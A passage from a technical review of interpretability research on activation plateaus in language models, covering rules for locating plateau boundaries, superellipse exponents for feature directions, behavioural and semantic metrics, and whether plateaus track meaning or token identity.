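Janiak and colleagues used another scale for the coloured planes that show stable regions emerging during training. They divided the distance from each of the three reference outputs by its largest value anywhere on the plane, which extends beyond the three reference activations. One remote output can therefore affect the colour of every other point. An output at distance 5 from the red reference gets a red value of 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 if the largest distance on the plane is 10, but 1 − 5/40 = 0.875 if the largest is 40. Larger extremes at later stages of training would make the patches look more solid. The narrowing of the transitions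 relative to the patches is the better evidence in those pictures, because larger extremes wouldn't produce it by themselves.

### Rules for where a plateau ends

Heimersheim and Mendel used a fixed KL threshold of 0.5. On the constant-speed path of the two-token model, KL crosses 0.1 at t = 0.48 and 0.5 at t = 0.70, where the original top token still has a probability of 60%. A KL of 0.5 is not a natural end point for a plateau, and KL never reaches it on the tiny path above.

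Setting the threshold at half of the final value avoids choosing a number in advance, but the boundary then depends on where the experimenter stops. KL reaches half of its final value at t = 0.83 on the full path, and stopping at t = 0.75 moves the boundary to t = 0.64. This rule also gives a boundary on every path whose output changes, even one without a plateau.

The steepest point can also fail to locate a boundary on a smooth path. For relative distance, the slope is the same everywhere on the constant-speed path, so no point is steepest. For KL, the slope is 8(p₀ − pₜ), where p₀ and pₜ are the original token's probabilities at the start and at t. This slope grows as pₜ falls, so the steepest point is the end of the path.

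| Rule applied to KL | Constant speed | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| KL reaches 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| KL reaches 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| KL reaches half of its final value | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| KL rises most steeply | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The boundary positions given by the four rules differ by at most 0.08 when the final state jumps, but by more than half the path's length on the constant-speed path.

Finlayson and colleagues look for peaks in the output's speed, a version of the steepest-point rule that needs no start or end output for scale. On the semicircle this speed is constant, so their method would correctly find no boundary. For rotations in random directions, they found peaks about 90° from a natural activation. Heimersheim and Mendel's KL curves for GPT-2 began to rise at about 40°. The gap may have several causes because the models differ, but even in one model a curve would begin to rise before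 its steepest point.

### Several rules on the same GPT-2 curves

Giglemiani and colleagues applied several rules to one set of response curves. The targets were the same four kinds as in their comparison of L2 distance and KL, but each push now took 100 steps of fixed length 0.5. Besides the steepest rise, they tried two other rules:

- The area rule draws a straight line from the start of the curve to each later point. It picks the point where the triangle under that line is largest relative to the area under the curve.
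- The linearity rule picks the first step at which the slope differs from the initial slope by more than 10%.

The table gives the average step at which each rule placed the boundary, with the steepest rise in KL for comparison.

| Target | Steepest rise (L2) | Area rule (L2) | Linearity rule (L2) | Steepest rise (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 41.9 | 24.2 | 45.5 |
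| Structured synthetic activation | 43.5 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 48.8 |
| Baseline synthetic activation | 49.6 | 49.3 | 32.9 | 54.8 |
| Vector from the normal distribution | 52.5 | 52.7 | 29.8 | 58.5 |

Switching from L2 distance to KL under the same rule moves the boundary by four to six steps, while keeping L2 distance and switching from the steepest-rise rule to the linearity rule moves it by 17 to 23 steps. The steepest-rise rule marks the fastest change in the curve and the linearity rule marks the first sign of acceleration, but an experimenter could reasonably call either point the end of the plateau.

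The linearity rule also reverses the order of the last two targets. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that curves towards baseline synthetic activations start with a higher slope, so a larger change is needed to reach 10%. A curve that starts less flat can therefore be measured as having a wider plateau.

The L2 curves required a linearity rule because they aren't flat before the sharp rise. They climb from the start in a roughly straight line whose slope varies from push to push, so "plateau" is a slightly loose term for them. The steepest-rise rule is also problematic because it assumes smooth curves, and many of the measured curves were irregular.

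A single crossing point also discards most of the curve. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the angle at which KL passes 0.5 separated pushes towards real activations from random pushes reasonably well, but the difference looked clearer in the full curves than in histograms of that angle. They also used the threshold to map sensitivity across mixtures of three directions. The direction towards another real activation broke the plateau sooner than nearby mixtures did, which suggested a local peak in sensitivity. However, each map compared that direction with only two random directions in a 768-dimensional space.

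### A threshold for each pair of directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied mixtures in June 2026, using a boundary rule designed for that purpose. They rotated the layer 2 activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each of 30 five-token web passages. For each direction and angle, they computed the median across the 30 passages of the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold T.

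They first tried one threshold for all directions, a fraction of the median height that the response reaches along random directions. This failed because the sensitivity of the directions varied too much, by a factor of up to about 70 under KL. The least sensitive directions never reached the threshold, and the most sensitive ones crossed it after a tiny rotation. They then set T separately for each pair of directions:

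T = 0.5 × the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

Both directions are then certain to cross T. But a direction no longer has a single plateau-breaking angle, because T depends on its partner. Suppose one direction reaches a maximum distance of 400. Paired with a direction that reaches 200, it breaks its plateau at a distance of 100. Paired with another that reaches 400, it does so at 200, which takes a larger rotation. The angles are meant for comparing directions within a pair. Ranking all directions by angle would mix up their sensitivity with the choice of partners.

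The threshold is also high. For the direction with the smaller maximum, it equals half of the largest change in output on that rotation.

### The superellipse exponent

For each pair, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the plateau-breaking angle along both directions and along mixtures of them. They first made the two directions perpendicular to the base activation and to each other. A mixture has the form cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, where φ runs from 0° to 90°. Write α₁ and α₂ for the plateau-breaking angles of the single directions and α for that of the mixture. They then looked for the exponent p that best fits

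(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

This equation describes a superellipse, which is a circle at p = 2 (in these rescaled coordinates) and approaches a square as p grows. At p = 2, only the size of a push matters, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is higher, a push that mixes directions has to go further to leave the plateau than a push along one direction. In the square limit, each direction has its own independent threshold, and the plateau breaks only when a push reaches one of them.

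For an equal mixture of two directions with the same plateau-breaking angle, the equation reduces to

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

This gives a sense of the effect's size. The last column assumes that each single direction breaks the plateau at 30°.

| p | sin α / sin α₁ | The mixture breaks the plateau at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.0° |
| 2.05 | 1.008 | 30.3° |
| 2.30 | 1.046 | 31.5° |
| 2.42 | 1.062 | 32.1° |
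| 3 | 1.122 | 34.1° |
| ∞ | 1.414 | 45.0° |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim care about p > 2 because a model with superposition would have to favour more features than an activation has dimensions. The response at p = 2 can't do this because it is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitivities as there are dimensions. Even with only two perpendicular features, it can score a mixture higher than one of the features. If their weights are 4 and 1, an equal mixture scores 2.5, while the weaker feature scores 1.

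An exponent above 2 removes this limit in principle, but a small increase above 2 changes little. At p = 2.42, the same mixture still scores about 2.2. An exponent of this size favours features over their mixtures when the features are about equally sensitive, but may not otherwise.

### Exponents for features and controls

The main candidate features were 33 contrastive directions built from matched sets of prompts. They covered 14 concepts (such as gender and wealth), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 pairs of directions with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would change what they represent.

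They also tested the most active latents of a sparse autoencoder and directions from MELBO, Mack and Turner's method of searching for pushes with the largest downstream effect. The controls were random directions, high-variance directions in real activations (from principal component analysis, or PCA), and average differences between randomly paired activations.

| Directions | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median |
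|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |

The contrastive result is the strongest because its interval does not overlap with any of the three controls' intervals, including that of the strictest control, random differences. The MELBO interval barely excludes 2 and overlaps with the controls' intervals. MELBO also selects directions for their large effect, so it would be unsurprising if mixing two of them gave a direction with a weaker effect.

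The typical distance between the measured points and the fitted curve was below 2%. For the pair of wealth and gender, it was 1.2%, with p = 2.40. Even these small errors matter, because an exponent of 2.30 pushes the boundary out by less than 5% at its widest point. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and the main evidence is the consistent difference between hundreds of pairs and their controls.

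Two more experiments support the link between the exponent and the directions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. They also built a small denoising network with 1,024 neurons and four to sixteen times as many known features. Its true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in Gemma.

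They take this as a sign that the contrastive directions may be imperfect copies of features with higher exponents. This is possible, but the small network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and they put little weight on its exact numbers.

### One conclusion survives a change of metric

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried cosine distance and KL in place of L2 distance, and set T to half and to double its normal value. They also varied the layers, text source, token position and perturbation method, and tested five other models. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed well above 2 throughout, and the median never fell below 2.11.

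Doubling T is a harsh test. T is normally half of the smaller maximum, so doubling it raises the threshold to that maximum, which the less responsive direction only just reaches.

This robustness follows partly from the method. The exponent describes the shape of a contour, which is a set of perturbations with equal response. Squaring every distance changes the value assigned to each contour but not its shape, so KL's quadratic growth at small perturbations can't change the exponent by itself.

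Transforming the distance can change the plateau-breaking angles even when the exponent stays the same. Suppose the distance along a single direction grows in proportion to the sine of the angle, and that p is 2.42. The distance reaches half of its maximum at 30° for the single direction and at 32.1° for an equal mixture. If the experimenter squares the distance and again uses half of the maximum as the threshold, the angles become 45° and 48.7°. Both angles increase by at least 15°, but the ratio of their sines is still 1.062 and the exponent is still 2.42.

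KL gives likely tokens more weight as well as squaring a distance, so the check could have come out differently. The result supports the claim that contrastive directions break plateaus sooner than their mixtures, relative to each direction's own sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the boundaries stay in place when the metric changes.

The controls also have a gap, because exponents for the different metrics are reported only for contrastive directions. If the weighting of tokens in KL tended to raise exponents, it would also raise them for random differences, so a KL exponent near 2 for random differences would make the check more convincing.

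### Explanations other than error correction

The exponents are not enough to determine what causes plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that even if the cause is a general learned robustness rather than error correction, the exponents still show a preference for certain directions.

Their other alternative is that the layers return stray activations to a lower-dimensional surface, which could happen without fixed feature directions. This is consistent with Finlayson and colleagues' finding that synthetic activations tended to shrink at many layers where natural ones grew, but approached the natural growth rate after more layers. A contrastive direction might then break the plateau early because it leads towards other natural activations, while some mixtures might lead away from them. The mixture of wealth and gender fits this account poorly, since text about poor women is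 common and steering along the mixture produces such text, yet the mixture's exponent is 2.40.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried to discover features by searching for directions that maximise the exponent. In preliminary, unpublished experiments, they found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

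## Answers, continuations and other downstream behaviour

All the metrics so far compare two runs at a single token position, whereas a behavioural metric compares the text that the two runs go on to produce. A scoring rule gives each text a label, such as correct or incorrect, yes or no, or about poverty or not. The score is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. If the model samples its text at random, the labels vary from run to run, so the score becomes a difference between two shares, such as the share of passages about poverty with and without the push.

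When the model generates text, the experimenter must also choose whether to push the activation only at the last prompt token or to keep pushing it at every generated token. Continuing to push repeats the same-sized push at each token, so the plateau may end at a much smaller push size.

### Wider and narrower plateaus

A behavioural plateau can be wider than a next-token plateau because many different texts receive the same behavioural label. If perturbing an activation changes the output from "The answer is 12" to "It's 12", the first token changes but the answer is still 12.

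The measured plateau can also be narrower. During generation, one changed token becomes part of the input for everything after it. A small push also has more chances to change a token in a long text. If a push changed the top token at 1% of positions, and the changes were independent, 63% of 100-token texts would contain at least one changed token. The real share is probably lower, because Felicio found that changed tokens tend to cluster. That study ran the original and compressed models on the same fixed text, so its counts exclude the further changes that a first changed token causes in free generation.

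Comparing only the first generated token can miss large changes in the rest of the text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 while it continued the prompt "The other day I met someone who", and published some of the continuations. Without steering, the person was interested in moving to Austin, Texas. With a 30° rotation towards poverty, he was too poor to buy food. With a 20° rotation towards femininity, the text described a woman's earrings and engagement ring, and with a 30° rotation towards both, it described a homeless woman. All four continuations begin with "was", so comparing their first tokens would show no change, although KL at that position might.

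These are single samples at one angle per direction, so they don't show where the topic changes. Another unsteered sample might have mentioned poverty by chance. A steering-strength curve would need many continuations at each of several angles, with the share about poverty plotted beside the KL from the same runs.

### One path, several questions

Marro and colleagues tested how a model's answer to a question changes along a path between "apples" and "bananas". They mixed the two words' embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for these tokens before its first layer) in varying proportions and put each mixture into a prompt in place of a word. They read the next-token probabilities without sampling text.

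In Llama 3 8B, the answer to "Are ★ red?", where ★ is a mixture of apples and bananas, changed smoothly from yes to no as the mixture moved from apples to bananas. The answer to "Are ★ a fruit?" was yes all the way. Similarly, on a path between "cats" and "dogs", the mixture was always identified as an animal, but the answer to whether it meowed depended on its position on the path.

The two fruit prompts begin with the same words, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The activations at the position of the mixture are therefore the same in every layer, whichever question follows. The boundary in the answers depends on how the model uses those activations at the later positions of the question, so it may differ between questions.

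The answer can change at different points on the same path depending on the question. In an invented example, suppose the model's state changes evenly as t goes from 0 to 1, and the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" is 3 − 6t for "Are they red?", −4 + 5t for "Do you peel them?" and 5 − t for "Are they fruit?". The answer changes at t = 0.5 for the first question and t = 0.8 for the second, and it does not change for the third.

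An open question can produce an answer at an intermediate point that neither endpoint gives. When Marro and colleagues asked for the most common colour of a mixture of red apples and yellow bananas, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 answered "green" partway between the two. They interpret this as knowledge of an intermediate fruit. A simpler explanation is that green is a plausible colour for both fruits. If, as t goes from 0 to 1, the logit of "red" falls linearly from 4 to 0, that of "yellow" rises linearly from 0 to 4, and that of "green" stays at 2.5, then "green" is the top answer from t = 0.375 to t = 0.625, even if the model represents no third fruit.

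Marro and colleagues also ran a larger test with 50 pairs of objects and four yes/no questions per pair. One question was about a property of both objects, two were about a property of only one of them, and one was about a property of neither. They used 40 steps per path and dropped the cases where the two sentences had different numbers of tokens, which left 59% of the records. In about 21% of these, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range set by its values at the two ends of the path. The share varied from 10% in Gemma 2 to 32% in Llama 3.

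Sharpness here is the steepest slope of the probability divided by its total range. On a path of length 1, a straight line would score 1, and the average was 6.2. A logit difference that moves evenly from 6 to −6 scores about 3 through the softmax alone, and would need a range of about 25 to score 6.2. This suggests that the layers sharpen the answers in addition to the softmax. But half of the questions should have the same answer at both ends, and for those the range is often small, so even a slight change in probability along the path could produce a high score.

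### Sampling noise

If a model answers yes 80% of the time without any push, two independent samples will disagree 32% of the time. A single pair of texts is therefore weak evidence of whether a push has changed anything. With 100 samples, the estimated share of yes answers has a standard error of 4 percentage points when the true share is 80% and 5 when it is 50%, so small changes near a boundary are hard to detect.

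Experimenters can avoid the noise by reading the answer's probability if it is one token, as Marro and colleagues did, or by using greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives the same text every time, unless rounding changes the choice between nearly tied tokens. But it follows only one of the texts the model might produce, so it can miss a large shift in the probabilities of the others.

For longer sampled texts, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that treats the model as a black box. It was designed for changed prompts or changed models, but it would work for a changed activation too:

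1. Sample k responses without the change and k with it.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, here a vector that represents a whole text, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair.
3. Compare the similarities within the unchanged group with those between the two groups, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
4. Shuffle the responses between the groups many times and recompute the divergence. If few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the change probably had an effect.

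The test can miss some real changes in behaviour. Suppose the unperturbed model outputs "yes" and "no" equally often, and the perturbation makes it always output "yes". About half of the pairs within the unperturbed group match, and so do about half of the pairs between the groups. The two sets of similarities look the same, even though the model no longer outputs "no".

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar use a measure that avoids this problem. They replace one input token with a close neighbour and compute the energy distance between the responses to the original input and the responses to the changed one. The energy distance is twice the average distance between the two groups of responses, minus the average distance within each group. If matching answers are at distance 0 and different ones at distance 1, the yes/no example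 gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the measure detects the change.

A plateau experiment would repeat such a test at every step of the path. With 50 steps and a 5% error rate per test, an experimenter should expect two or three false alarms even if the push has no effect anywhere. A search for the first significant step would therefore need to correct for repeated testing, which Rauba and colleagues allow for.

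### The scoring rule

The rule used to score a model's text can change where a plateau appears to end, even when the text stays the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports an extreme example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Changing the filter that extracts the final answer raised one model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was identical. In a plateau experiment, a strict filter could record a sudden loss of correct answers when a push to the activations had changed only the format of the answers.

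The number of labels also affects which changes in behaviour are detected. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) grade factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A push that turns a wrong answer into a refusal changes the label under this scheme, but not under a scheme with only right and wrong. For mathematics, they treat equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, so a change of notation does not count as a change of behaviour.

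An experimenter who saves the generated texts can easily separate the effect of sampling noise from that of the scoring rule. Scoring the same texts with a second rule isolates the effect of the rule. To isolate the noise, the experimenter can sample the unperturbed model twice and score both sets with the same rule.

### Flat accuracy and changed answers

Accuracy over a set of questions, a popular behavioural metric, can stay flat while many of the answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this in quantized models, whose numbers are stored with fewer bits. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

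About as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though there are several ways to be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two answer options. The gap is smaller when the answer is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it averaged 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

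If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, then at those rates 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If 30 of those 53 become right, accuracy is still 60%, although about 83 answers are different. Dutta and colleagues count only the 60 that switch between right and wrong. On MMLU, also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their figures by about 43%.

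Later work found the same pattern more widely. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public records. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different questions right. Singh also compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B with each other on GSM8K. Between the two versions, 9.12% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right, so their accuracies differed by 0.58 percentage points.

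Many verdicts can change while accuracy stays nearly the same, even without compression. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning and gave both versions to 13 models, using deterministic decoding so that sampling couldn't cause the differences. Accuracy typically moved by 0% to 5%, while up to 23% of questions got a different verdict. For GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions, taking the most common verdict across the rewordings lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points but changed the verdict on 21.8% of the questions.

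None of these studies perturbed activations, so they can't show how wide an accuracy plateau is. They do show that a flat accuracy curve is weak evidence of a plateau around each prompt. The answers to many prompts may already have changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving accuracy about the same. Plotting the share of changed answers next to accuracy would reveal these changes.

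Perplexity has the same weakness. It depends on the average log-probability a model gives to a text's actual next tokens, so gains on some tokens can offset losses on others. KL is never negative at any position, so its values can't cancel this way. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL and the share of answers that switched.

KL and the number of changed tokens don't determine the change in accuracy. Felicio compared two methods of pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, on Gemma-3-4B. At a matched KL of 0.10 on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of changed top tokens, one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Accuracy here seems to depend more on which tokens change than on how many.

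A changed answer also adds little to what the model's confidence already indicates about whether the original was wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, scoring each signal by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The spread of the model's answer probabilities scored 0.682, and the best measure of disagreement with a lower-precision copy scored 0.684.

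To claim that accuracy is flat, an experimenter also needs enough questions. Singh gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which applies equally to two positions on a path. If d is the share of questions whose verdict changes and m is the largest difference in accuracy that counts as flat, the required number is about

6.18 × d / m².

This gives an 80% chance of confirming flatness when the true accuracy hasn't changed. With d = 12%, the median in Singh's records, and a margin of m = 2 percentage points, this requires 1,855 questions. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many.

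### Merging tokens with the same meaning

A meaning-level metric counts different wordings of the same content as the same output. For single tokens, the simplest version adds up the probabilities of synonyms before comparing the distributions.

In the two-token example from earlier, let a be "big" and b be "large". Merging them gives a single group with probability 1 all along the path, so the change of top token disappears and the KL is zero.

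A third token makes the example a little more realistic:

| | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "big" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "large" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "old" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Top token | big | large |
| Probability of "big" or "large" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

KL between the two distributions is 1.46 before merging and zero after it.

Merging can never increase KL, because KL splits exactly into two parts that can't be negative:

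KL = KL between the groups + Σ (group's original probability × KL within the group).

The first part measures the change between meanings, and the second measures the change between wordings of the same meaning. In the table, the second part accounts for all of the change. With a fixed threshold, a plateau is therefore at least as wide after merging as it was before. This doesn't hold if the threshold is half of the final value, because merging lowers that value too.

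Merging tokens that share a meaning can create a boundary where the top token doesn't change. Suppose "small" has a probability of 0.40, and "big" and "large" have 0.30 each. The top token is "small", but the most probable meaning is "big or large", at 0.60. If a push to the activation raises "small" to 0.52 and lowers the other two to 0.24 each, the top token stays the same, but the most probable meaning changes to "small".

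Synonyms are also rarely interchangeable in every context. After "my", the token "big" may lead to "sister", meaning an older sister, while "large" would not. Many first tokens cannot be grouped by meaning. All four steered continuations, for example, opened with "was", which belongs with neither poverty nor Austin. In these cases the experimenter has to compare longer texts.

### Grouping whole continuations

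An experimenter can sample several continuations from each run, group them by meaning, and compare how much of each run's output falls into each group. A second language model can do the grouping by checking whether two texts imply each other. Rauba and colleagues compare embeddings instead of using groups. To show why wording alone is a poor guide, they note that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" make the same recommendation but can have different probabilities.

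Both methods depend on another model to compare the meanings of texts. That model can create a false boundary by separating texts with the same meaning, or hide a real one by grouping texts with different meanings. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects only differences that affect the similarity score. An embedding may place two texts close together because they differ only by the word "not", even though they give opposite advice.

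Another problem with implication is that a model that tests for it with a threshold may match text 1 with text 2 and text 2 with text 3, but not text 1 with text 3. The groups then depend on the order in which the experimenter compares the texts.

Faghih and colleagues checked that their reworded questions kept the same meaning by using a language model as a judge and then a separate model that tested implication in both directions. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with these checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the set of questions. If 5% of rewordings changed the meaning, independently of each other, about 23% of sets with five rewordings would still contain at least one with a different meaning. Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with stricter checks by several judges, so such errors probably don't explain their results.

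When measuring a plateau, the kind of labelling error matters as much as the error rate. Suppose each text has one of two meanings, and the grouping model mislabels 5% of texts at random. If the true share of texts with one meaning rises from 0 to 1 along the path, the measured share rises from 0.05 to 0.95. It still crosses 0.5 at the same place, so the boundary doesn't move.

Errors that depend on wording are worse because taking more samples can't correct them. For example, if a push changes every "is suggested" to "we suggest", and the grouping model wrongly separates the two, the score jumps from 0 to 1 although the recommendation is the same. To detect such an error, the experimenter would have to read texts from both sides of the supposed boundary, or have people label them without knowing which side they came from.

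## Whether plateaus follow meaning or token identity

Janiak and colleagues' suggestion that stable regions correspond to semantic distinctions is hard to test because prompts with different meanings usually also contain different words and lead to different predictions. Either difference alone might produce a boundary.

### Six pairs of prompts

The argument for meaning has three steps:

1. The path between two prompts with similar meanings crosses no boundary, so they share a region.
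2. The path between two prompts with dissimilar meanings crosses a boundary, so they lie in different regions.
3. Regions therefore mark differences of meaning.

Janiak and colleagues illustrated this in Qwen2-0.5B with six pairs of prompts. They labelled each pair dissimilar (D) or similar (S). The prompts in a pair differ only in their last token.

| Pair | Shared opening | Last tokens | Top predictions |
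|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The house at the end of the street was | very / in | "quiet" / "a" |
| D2 | He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had | "late" / "been" |
| D3 | And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | "mom" / full stop |
| S1 | She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | not listed |
| S2 | In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in | not listed |
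| S3 | The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | not listed |

The D curves have two plateaus with a sharp jump between them, while the S curves are nearly straight. This fits the argument, but Janiak and colleagues chose the labels by their own judgement, and meaning isn't the most obvious difference between the two groups. Both prompts in D2 describe a man checking the time, and either could continue with him being late. They differ mainly in the grammatical form of the next word. In D3, "her" can begin a phrase such as "her mom", while "him" can't. In S3, by contrast, both adjectives lead naturally to "view".

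The D pairs therefore differ in what can come next at least as much as in what they describe. The S pairs probably have similar next-token distributions. If so, we can't use these six pairs to distinguish the effect of similar meaning from the effect of similar next-token predictions.

The contrast between the two groups was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. The result could also be explained in terms of meaning, since a better model could make finer distinctions of meaning too, such as between mist and dust.

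Step 1 has a separate weakness, since a nearly straight relative curve doesn't by itself show that two prompts share a plateau.

### The straightest and steepest curves

In an appendix, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same relationship in a large set of unrelated prompt pairs, which they sorted by the steepest slope of the relative distance. Pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs above 10 had different last tokens. Janiak and colleagues present this as quantitative evidence that stable regions are related to semantic similarity.

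However, sharing a last token is a poor measure of similar meaning. One pair below 1.2 joins a passage about a tune, ending in "Jockey to the", with a passage about a furniture sale, ending in "barely paid the". The passages in other pairs in this group also have little in common besides their last token, which is "and", "a", "in", a comma or a line break.

The matching last tokens among pairs below 1.2 are also stronger evidence than the different last tokens among the steep pairs. Suppose that commas, line breaks and "the" each make up 6% of last tokens, "and" and "of" each make up 3%, and all other tokens are rare. Two random passages would then share a last token about 1.3% of the time. Chance alone would therefore give the steep pairs different last tokens, but the repeated matches below 1.2 are far too unlikely to be a coincidence.

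In the example of the tune and the furniture sale, the experimenter inserts the activation of "the" from the furniture passage into the passage about the tune. Only one layer has run, so this activation probably still depends mostly on the token "the". Later attention layers still use the words about the tune, so the patched run probably still predicts how the tune's title continues. The straight curve suggests that the two activations of "the" have similar effects in one passage, but it doesn't show that the model treats the two passages alike.

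A short path can also look straight wherever it lies. Suppose the output depends on a position x through the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which has a boundary at x = 0. The steepest slope, relative to the total change on the path, is then:

| Path | What it crosses | Steepest relative slope |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to 6 | Plateau, boundary, plateau | 3.0 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | The middle of the boundary | 1.02 |
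| −6 to −5 | Only the plateau | 1.58 |

A cut-off of 1.2 would wrongly count the short path across the boundary as lying within one region, and would exclude the path that stays on the plateau. Two activations of the same token after one layer are probably close together, so their curves might be straight only because the paths are short. Reporting the distance between the two activations would help check this.

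In most of the steep examples that Janiak and colleagues print, one passage ends in a line break and the other in a word. Almost anything can follow a line break, and it has little meaning of its own. These pairs show that the model responds very differently to a line break than to a word, but they are weak evidence about whether it separates topics.

### Input tokens and predicted tokens

"Token identity" can refer to two things. The input token is the last token of the prompt, which strongly influences the activation at its own position after one layer. The predicted token is the one that the model ranks highest to come next. Either could explain some of the results:

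| Prompts | Curve | Meaning | Last input token | Prediction along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S3 | Nearly straight | Similar | Different | Probably changes little |
| D1 to D3 | Sharp jump | Labelled dissimilar | Different | Changes |
| Unrelated, slope below 1.2 | Nearly straight | Unrelated | Same | Probably changes little |
| Unrelated, slope above 10 | Sharp jump | Unrelated | Different | Probably changes |

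The last input token differs within all six S and D pairs, so whether the tokens match can't explain the contrast between S and D. It also doesn't explain why slopes vary so widely among unrelated pairs, since nearly all of them end in different tokens. How much the tokens differ could still matter, because words like "breathtaking" and "spectacular" may have similar activations from the start.

The meaning of the whole prompt can't explain why some unrelated pairs give straight curves and others give steep ones, because the passages are unrelated in both cases. The semantic claim could still hold if the relevant meaning is that of the last token in its context, since "the" means much the same in both passages. But at this early layer, a token's meaning is hard to tell apart from its identity.

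Only the last column matches the curve in every row, so a change in prediction is the simplest single explanation. However, three of the four entries in that column are guesses, because Janiak and colleagues list top predictions only for the D pairs.

Their experiment could settle part of the question if the outputs are still available. Among the unrelated pairs with different last input tokens, the top predicted token will stay the same along some paths and change along others. If the curves are steep only where it changes, that would be evidence that plateaus follow the predicted token rather than the input token. It would not test whether they follow meaning, because passages that lead to different predictions usually also differ in meaning.

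### Three replies in favour of meaning

A next-token distribution can itself be treated as a description of meaning. In Mabrok's framework, two states are close in meaning if they produce nearly identical distributions, whatever their Euclidean distance. The region where a token is most probable is called a "concept region". Linking meaning to prediction is reasonable because the plausible next words after "Mary broke the" mostly name rigid objects of moderate size, so a model that predicts well must represent something about breaking.

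The next token reflects only part of a prompt's meaning. "Half of eight is" and "The number of seasons in a year is" should both lead to "four", though they are about different things. If we define meaning by the next-token distribution, the claim that plateaus follow meaning becomes a claim about prediction. KL divergence would then be the natural metric, because a distance between final states also counts changes that don't affect the distribution.

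Another reply is that plateaus already exist in intermediate layers, before the softmax. But this doesn't show whether the plateaus follow meaning or token identity, because the input token influences the activations from the start, and the layers may begin computing a prediction long before the model outputs it.

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim raise the possibility that plateau boundaries might separate distinct but related semantic categories. They take a hint of this from Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, who found that classification networks magnify the space around their decision boundaries. That finding supports the view that plateaus follow token identity at least as well, because a classifier's decision boundary separates the labels it can output, and a language model's labels are next tokens.

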